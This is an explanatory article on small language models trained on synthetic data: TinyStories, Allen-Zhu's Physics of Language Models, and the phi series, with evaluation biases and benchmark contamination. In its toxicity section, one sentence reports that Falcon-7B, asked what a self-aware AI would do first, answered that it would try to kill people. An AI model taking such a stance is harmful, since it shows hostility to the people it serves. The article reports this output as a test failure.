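The models learn grammar first and creativity last. The narrowest 12-layer model has almost the same grammar score as GPT-2-large but is much less consistent, and during training the grammar scores level off before the others. The best creativity score is 7.13, compared with 8.21 for GPT-4. Consistency appears to improve more gradually than Eldan and Li suggest when they say it "emerges" between widths 64 and 128. In 12-layer models with widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512, the consistency scores are 4.75, 7.20, 8.38 and 9.11. The loss on unseen stories falls at a similar pace, from 2.02 to 1.62, 1.34 and 1.19.

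They also found that a model's knowledge of facts depends more on its width, and its ability to keep track of context more on its number of layers. At width 768, adding a second layer raises the instruction-following score from 5.81 to 7.97, but it also adds parameters, which could explain the gain. Stronger evidence is that a two-layer model of width 256 scores 7.23, while a one-layer model of width 1,024 scores only 6.09, even though its single layer has eight times as many parameters as the narrower model's two layers combined.

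The evidence about facts is thinner and comes from short prompts that Eldan and Li wrote by hand, nine on facts and six on context. In one context prompt, Alice has an apple and a carrot in her bag, takes out the apple and reaches in again. A one-layer model had her take out the apple again, while a smaller eight-layer model had her take out the carrot. The one-layer model got some facts right but failed every context prompt, while the model of width 64 sometimes kept track of the context but got no facts right. Eldan and Li call these findings "only suggestive".

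### Can the grader be trusted?

GPT-4 wrote part of the training data and also graded the results, so it may have favoured models that had learned to write like it. In *Preference Leakage*, Dawei Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of bias. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, fine-tuned smaller "student" models on the answers, and used the same three models as judges. In the comparisons between GPT-4o and Gemini, a student's win rate under its own teacher was about a quarter higher than its average under the two judges. Between GPT-4o and Llama there was almost no bias. The smallest students benefited most, possibly because they learn mainly surface features such as format. This is worrying for TinyStories because its models are very small.

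Model judges also rate stories differently from people. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's scores differed from human ones on all 11 dimensions of creativity and strongly favoured machine-written stories. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by models that reason before answering with stories by models that don't. A model judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while people preferred it in 55.2%.

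Other measurements suggest a smaller problem. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges gave models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) summarizes the research on self-preference as showing an effect that is real but small, uneven and mostly a matter of style.

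For TinyStories, the bias is mainly a problem for the comparison with GPT-2, which learned from web pages and writes differently. It matters less when comparing TinyStories models with one another, since they all imitate the same writers and their scores broadly follow the loss, which is measured without a grader. GPT-2's worst failures are also easy to see by reading the text. Given the opening of a story about a sad, talking pumpkin, GPT-2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, continued with text about Paris and then about respecting beaten opponents. The gap in scores would probably exist without the bias, though the bias may exaggerate it.

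### Copying and recombination

A small model could also score well by copying its training data. To check, Eldan and Li cut 100 training stories after roughly the first 40% and had their models finish them. The new endings shared few word pairs with the originals, and most sequences of four or five words in them appeared nowhere in the training data. Eldan and Li also searched the whole dataset for the story closest to each ending. In the example they print, the closest match contained 29% of the ending's word pairs.

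In another experiment, Eldan and Li removed every training example that combined a summary with a list of required words. A model with 33 million parameters could still handle prompts that combined the two, although in the one story shown it used the three required words but left out an operation that the summary called for. These checks rule out plain copying and swapping names. Eldan and Li acknowledge they could not rule out "complex template matching", where a model reuses a plot with new details, because nobody has a good measure of whether a plot is new.

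### Heads and neurons with visible roles

Eldan and Li also examined the attention heads in a one-layer model with 16 heads. Some heads linked each token to others at a fixed distance, and others linked tokens by meaning. In a story about a lost banana, one head linked "the" and "a" to "banana", while another linked many words to the characters' names. They suggest that the distance-based heads help the model produce small grammatical words, while the meaning-based heads help it keep track of what the story is about.

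To study individual neurons, Eldan and Li ran 20 stories through a model with a million parameters and listed the tokens that activated each neuron most strongly. Of the first two neurons in the second-to-last layer, one responded to pronouns used as subjects and the other to actions. The neuron with the strongest response of all was activated when a story introduced its main character. In contrast, the first two neurons in a layer of GPT-2-XL had no obvious role.

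Two neurons are a very small sample from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, found heads and neurons associated with storytelling in larger networks, including Llama-3.1-8B. Disabling selected neurons damaged predictions more for strongly narrative texts than for others, which is better evidence of the neurons' role than a list of tokens. So larger networks also have parts with recognisable roles, though such parts may be easier to find in a tiny one. Some of what researchers find in a tiny model may be peculiar to its data. Finke and colleagues found that the strongest link learned by a one-layer model trained on TinyStories led from the start of a text to "once".

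### What made the stories easy to learn?

Eldan and Li showed that a model with fewer than 10 million parameters can write consistent English if its training text is simple enough. But their comparison with GPT-2 changes many things at once. Web text differs from TinyStories in vocabulary, subject, length and form, and it has many authors. OpenAI also trained GPT-2 for a far broader job, so doing worse than a specialized model at children's stories does not make it a worse model. The models' sizes are also hard to compare. Finke and colleagues point out that the "33M" in a TinyStories model's name leaves out the parameters that represent its vocabulary, and that the full count is 68 million.

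Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, varied the difficulty of the language separately. They used Llama-3.1-8B to write one set of stories from the TinyStories template and another from prompts that asked for advanced vocabulary and a college-educated audience. They trained models of up to 33 million parameters on each set. Models trained on the harder stories became just as coherent, and did so sooner. These stories were about as hard to read as FineWeb-Edu, a collection of filtered web pages, but models trained on the web pages fell much further short of the coherence of their training text.

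A better predictor was the number of different short word sequences in a dataset. The machine-written stories, whether for children or adults, had far fewer than the web text. This supports Eldan and Li's suspicion that small models struggle because of the breadth of their training data, and it rules out childlike language as the explanation. The random words make the stories more varied than a language model's output would otherwise be, but the stories are still much more repetitive than the web text. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick did not vary repetitiveness separately from other properties, so the cause could be something that accompanies it, such as a consistent structure.

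They also found that the models became much less coherent when given openings from a dataset they weren't trained on, even another synthetic one. This sharp drop didn't occur between TinyStories and its near-copy.

Other researchers doubt that the stories hold together as well as GPT-4's marks suggest. Hugging Face's *NSTS* is a set of models trained on parts of TinyStories. In its reported results, fluency kept rising with model size and training, but narrative coherence never exceeded 2.43 out of 5, roughly the score for a story that resolves but has gaps. Seven attempts to improve coherence, including richer data and longer training, failed. The model description attributes this limit to next-token prediction itself, but results from models of up to 33 million parameters can't establish that for larger ones. A story can also get a high mark for consistency with its opening and still have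 a weak plot.

### From a small world to a large model

There is some evidence that these small models behave like large ones. Eldan and Li found, though from few data points, that the best model size followed a power law in the amount of computation, as others had found for large models.

But the simplicity of the stories also limits what researchers can observe. At 12 layers, widening the network from 768 to 1,024 did not improve loss or consistency. This may mean that larger networks don't help in general, or only that these stories are too simple for a larger network to learn more from them. Bubeck wanted to explain how models learn to translate and to explain jokes, but TinyStories has no material for studying either.

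Later papers have reused parts of the method. *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026) provides similar stories in 17 South Asian languages, and *TF3-RO-50M* (2026) trains small Romanian models on synthetic fables. *Narrative-UFET* (2026) reuses the grading prompt but replaces GPT-4 with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model.

### Allen-Zhu's "Physics of Language Models"

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu leads a separate programme with a similar name, and has done part of the work with Yuanzhi Li. According to the abstract of *Physics of Language Models*, his talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, the programme divides intelligence into dimensions such as language structure, knowledge and reasoning. For each dimension, it varies the amount, type, difficulty and format of synthetic data and probes the network's internal workings. The goal is to find "universal laws of all LLMs" rather than facts about a particular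 version of GPT or Llama.

Allen-Zhu and Li's data are more artificial than TinyStories. To study knowledge, for example, they trained models on biographies of invented people. Because they had made up every birthday and employer, they knew exactly what a model could have learned, and they could change how often a fact appeared or in how many wordings. Eldan and Li didn't have that control over TinyStories, because they chose three words and some features for each story and left the rest to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When one of their models correctly answers that cows can't fly, they don't know how many of the stories included that fact.

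TinyStories models write English that anyone can read and judge, and they have to use grammar, facts and reasoning together. An experiment on invented biographies can isolate a cause more cleanly, but it studies one ability at a time, in text unlike most of what people write. Researchers would still have to find the same pattern in models trained on ordinary language before calling the result a universal law.

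## The phi models: testing data quality at a useful scale

The phi models are small language models that Microsoft Research began releasing in June 2023. The first, phi-1, has 1.3 billion parameters and writes short Python functions. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) described it in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, whose nineteen authors included Bubeck, Eldan and Yuanzhi Li. They took from TinyStories the idea that better data can partly make up for a smaller model, and the technique of putting constraints in the prompts to force variety in the generated text. They also followed the GPT-4 study in testing the model on new tasks as well as fixed benchmarks. Code allowed a harder test than children's stories, because other developers had already published scores for much larger coding models.

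### A textbook for a small model

Gunasekar and colleagues thought ordinary code was poor teaching material. In random samples, they found files that made no sense without other files, files that only set constants or laid out buttons, and algorithms buried in badly documented functions.

The team started with about 35 billion tokens of Python from The Stack, a collection of openly licensed code, and from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples by their educational value for a student learning basic coding. The team used these ratings to train a simple classifier, which picked out about 6 billion of the 35 billion tokens. GPT-3.5 then wrote just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks, with constraints on topic and audience, and about 180 million tokens of exercises, with constraints on function names.

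Each exercise briefly describes a function, and the solution is the function's code. HumanEval, the team's main benchmark, has the same format. It contains 164 problems, and a model solves one if its code passes a set of tests.

The cleanest comparison used networks with 350 million parameters. Trained on the unfiltered code, the network levelled off at 12.19% on HumanEval (20 of 164 problems), even after about 200 billion tokens. A network trained on the filtered code reached 17.68% (29 problems) with fewer than half as many updates, and adding the textbooks raised the score to 20.12% (33 problems). Gaining nine problems with less training is fair evidence that the filter helped, but the further gain of four from adding the textbooks could be luck.

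The exercises made a much bigger difference. After pretraining on the filtered code and the textbooks, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 29%, and fine-tuning on the exercises raised its score to 50.6%. StarCoder, an open coding model with 15.5 billion parameters, scored 33.6%, or about 41% with a more helpful prompt.

Fine-tuning also seemed to make phi-1 better at tasks the exercises didn't cover. None of the exercises used Pygame, a library for writing games, yet phi-1 could write a Pygame program that moved a ball around the screen. Before fine-tuning, the model called functions that made no sense in context. A fine-tuned version with 350 million parameters followed the logic of the request but got the library's functions wrong. Gunasekar and colleagues call such abilities emergent, and suggest that fine-tuning helped the model reorganise what it had learned in pretraining. But they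 chose the examples themselves and compared only two sizes. A simpler explanation is that the model had already learned some Pygame and the exercises taught it to follow instructions.

phi-1 was also fragile. It could write a neural network with three layers from a description but failed when the description asked for four, then tended to succeed again if the prompt began with a line loading the right library.

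### How much came from near-matches?

Since the exercises have the same format as HumanEval, some might be near-copies of its problems. Gunasekar and colleagues first searched for shared runs of 13 words and found four, all harmless. They considered this check too crude, because two exercises can ask for the same program in different words. So they compared the code itself, measuring both its overall similarity and how closely the structure of two programs matched. They removed every exercise whose similarity to a HumanEval problem exceeded a threshold and retrained phi-1 on the rest.

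| Threshold | HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1, retrained | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (5% of exercises removed) | 71 with a close match | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| | 93 without | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| | All 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |
| 0.80 (40% removed) | 116 with a close match | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| | 48 without | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| | All 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |

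After losing 40% of its exercises, phi-1 still beats StarCoder by 74 problems to 68, which the team calls "a large margin". Splitting the problems by whether they closely match one of the exercises is more informative. At the 0.95 threshold, the original phi-1's entire lead over StarCoder came from problems with a close match. It solved 81.7% of these but only 26.9% of the others, where StarCoder solved 29.0%.

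Part of the contrast is because the matched problems were easier, since StarCoder also did about twice as well on them. When the researchers removed the closest matches, phi-1 lost only five of those 71 problems and gained five among the others. So the near-matches probably helped, but phi-1 doesn't seem to have reached 50.6% by memorising them.

A separate team, with no access to the exercises, then wrote 50 unusual problems in the HumanEval format, and GPT-4 graded the answers. phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. Gunasekar and colleagues call phi-1's score "significantly higher", but a one-point difference on 50 problems is too small to support that claim.

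Even a tie is impressive for phi-1, which has a twelfth of StarCoder's parameters and was trained on 7 billion tokens rather than a trillion, although StarCoder covers many programming languages and phi-1 only Python. These results support the claim that carefully chosen data can make a small model good at a narrow task. They are weaker evidence about data quality in general, because the data included so much practice in the format of the test. In the 350-million-parameter networks, filtering and textbooks together added 8 points. A network of that size reached 45% when the exercises were added.

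### Synthetic text against web text

In *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (September 2023), Li, Bubeck and colleagues applied the recipe to common sense. They chose 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text about science, daily life and theory of mind, including samples of web pages in the prompts to make the text more varied. They trained phi-1.5, which has the same architecture as phi-1, on this text and phi-1's training data. They also trained one version on only filtered web text and code, and another on a mixture of all these sources.

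| Test | Web only | phi-1.5 | Mixture | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 60.4% | 73.4% | 74.0% | 69.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 47.8% | 47.6% | 48.4% | 57.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | below 3% | 40.2% | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| HumanEval (Python) | 17.2% | 34.1% | 41.4% | 12.8% |

This comparison is closer to a controlled experiment than the one with StarCoder because the architecture is fixed. The synthetic text greatly improved reasoning but did not help on HellaSwag, which Li and colleagues think relies more on memorised knowledge. But the training data differed in more than its source. The web-only version had none of phi-1's coding exercises, and phi-1.5 solved the mathematics problems by writing code. The synthetic textbooks also contained exercises with answers, so the advantage may again come partly from practice at answering questions.

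Li and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on almost no web text would produce less toxic output. They wrote 86 prompts to provoke toxic responses and graded the results by hand. phi-1.5 failed on 34 of them, compared with 54 for Llama-2-7B and 50 for Falcon-7B. One prompt asked for the first thing an AI would do after becoming self-aware. Falcon-7B's response was about trying to kill people, while phi-1.5's was about trying to understand their motives. The synthetic data probably helped, though the models also differ in other ways. Failing on about 40% of the prompts is still a poor result. The language model that generated the textbooks was itself trained on web text, so some of the web's faults could have passed into phi-1.5 through them.

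Bubeck and his colleagues released phi-1.5 without safety training so that others could study toxic output, invented facts and the internal workings of language models. Because the model is small, such experiments need little computing power. It comes close to the sample of pure water that Bubeck wanted, except that outsiders didn't receive its synthetic training data. Without that data, they can examine a fault but can't remove the text that may have caused it and train the model again.

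### From phi-2 to phi-4

The later models were larger. Phi-2 has 2.7 billion parameters and phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion, according to *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025). For phi-3, the developers looked for a mixture of data suited to a model's size, which they called the "data optimal regime". *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that scores on some benchmarks improved much less between 7 and 14 billion parameters than between 3.8 and 7 billion, and suggests that the mixture may not have suited the largest model. If so, the quality of training data depends partly on the size of the model trained on it.

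phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) explain why text written by a language model might be easier to learn from. A person's solution to a mathematics problem may begin with the answer, which the person found by working on paper. A model that learns to predict this text has to produce the answer before the steps. A language model can't go back and put the answer first, so its solutions tend to proceed in an order that another model can follow. This fits Bubeck's observation that GPT-4 did badly when it named an answer at once.

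The phi-4 team also measured how much a single token can matter. They stopped a solution after each token, had the model finish it many times, and counted how often the final answer was right. In one solution by GPT-4o, the chance of success started at 31%, and some single tokens changed it by 20 percentage points or more. Often such a token led to a harder route without being a mistake. The team then trained phi-4 to prefer the better token at these points, which improved its scores on reasoning tests.

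Other experiments showed the limits of synthetic data. A 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic data did better than the 14-billion-parameter phi-3 on most tests, including by 12.1 points on HumanEval, but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. When half the training data consisted of rewritten web pages, the model scored 7.7 points lower than phi-3 on TriviaQA. In the final mixture, 40% of the training tokens were synthetic data other than rewritten web text. The remaining 60% came from web text, rewritten web text, code, and sources such as books and academic papers.

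### Were the benchmark scores inflated?

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) looked for inflated scores on GSM8K. The researchers, at the training-data company Scale AI, had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k. Human solvers found the new problems about as hard as the old ones, and perhaps slightly easier.

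All six phi models in the study did worse on the new problems. phi-2 fell from 56.6% to 50.4%, phi-1.5 from 32.4% to 27.4%, and one version of phi-3-mini from 78.8% to 74.8%. GPT-4 did slightly better on the new problems than on the old. With a different prompt, which used worked examples from outside GSM8K, phi-2's gap shrank by roughly half and the gap for that version of phi-3-mini almost disappeared, but phi-1.5's gap stayed at 5 points.

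So the phi scores were somewhat inflated, but the models could still reason. phi-2 solved half of the new problems, not far behind Llama-2-70B, which solved 54.4% with over 25 times as many parameters. Zhang and colleagues think leaked questions explain only part of the pattern across models. Developers can also choose the version of a model that scores best on a benchmark, or collect training data that resembles the benchmark. Synthetic exercises make such data especially easy to get, even for a developer who removes every test question.

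Abdin and colleagues tested phi-4 on the November 2024 AMC 10 and 12, mathematics competitions for American school students, which took place after they had collected all the training data. Random guessing would earn about 30 of the 150 points. Their three final candidate models averaged more than 89, and phi-4 outscored much larger models. They had seen the scores of two candidates before choosing the third, but say they chose it for other reasons. The results are good evidence that phi-4's mathematical ability is real, though they can't settle whether the same is true of earlier phi models.

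### Copying from a stronger teacher

Another objection is that the phi models get their abilities from the larger models that wrote their training data. Abdin and colleagues largely accept this for the earlier models, which they describe as distilling GPT-4, but argue that phi-4 goes beyond distillation. It beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on graduate-level science questions (56.1% against 50.6%) and competition mathematics (80.4% against 74.6%). GPT-4o did better on the other eleven benchmarks in the comparison.

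A student model can outperform its teacher if the teacher's answers are filtered before training. For many questions, the phi-4 team generated several answers and kept the most common one. If a teacher answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a majority of five independent attempts will be correct 68% of the time, so the student learns from better answers than the teacher usually gives. The real gain is smaller because attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes. The team also checked generated code by running it. They found that questions written by people were substantially more useful than synthetic ones. Phi-4 is therefore more than a copy of its teacher, but its training still depended on a teacher that could already solve many of the problems.

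The teacher also takes compute to train and run. Pretraining phi-1 took about 770 processor-hours, which excludes training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and using them to prepare its data. Phi-4 took far more compute than phi-1. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that it trained for 21 days on 1,920 H100 processors, or nearly a million processor-hours. Many students can share an existing teacher, and a small model still takes less compute to run. Even so, phi-1 shows only that a model can learn an ability with little compute when a capable model already exists to teach it.

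### Later experiments on synthetic textbooks

Outsiders couldn't repeat the phi experiments exactly, because Gunasekar and colleagues had left out, "for proprietary reasons", details of how they generated the data. Other researchers have since produced their own textbooks for training models.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Models trained only on synthetic textbooks predicted ordinary English text notably worse than models trained on unfiltered web pages. Models trained on one-third textbooks and two-thirds web text overtook those trained on web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but this advantage seemed to shrink in larger models. Rewritten web pages worked better than textbooks. When they made up one-third of the mixture, models with larger training sets reached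 the same loss five to ten times faster than with web text alone.

These results are compatible with phi-1.5's, because Kang and colleagues measured loss on text that excluded code and mathematics, while phi-1.5's gains were mostly in reasoning. Training on textbooks may improve a model's reasoning but make it worse at predicting other text, which would also fit the drop on TriviaQA. Kang and colleagues also found that an 8-billion-parameter teacher did at least as well as a 70-billion-parameter one at rewriting web pages.

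In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked what makes a synthetic textbook useful. They generated 686,000 books and used them to replace the ordinary books that made up 8% of the tokens in a training mixture. The average score on 28 benchmarks rose from 54.81 to 55.90. Training on the same text with each section as a separate document gave 54.88. Joining sections from different books into documents of the original length gave 54.89, so length alone didn't explain the benefit. Rewriting source documents one at a time gave 54.73, no better than ordinary books.

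Here the researchers changed one property of the data while keeping the words the same, which the phi-1 comparisons never did. The gain is only about one point, and they trained each version once. But whole books also beat the joined sections when the researchers repeated the comparison with Llama-3-8B, so the order of the material probably matters. Writing the books took about 20,000 processor-hours, a substantial part of the total, since each main training run took about 18,000 on a different type of chip.

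### Bubeck's move to OpenAI

Bubeck left Microsoft for OpenAI in October 2024. The phi-4 report, which came out two months later, still lists him under Microsoft Research. The report mainly serves the second of the Physics of AGI project's two aims, improving models, and most of its experiments help the team choose data or refine training. Microsoft continued the phi line without him and in 2025 released Phi-4-reasoning, fine-tuned on worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. Bubeck now works at OpenAI on using AI for mathematics research.
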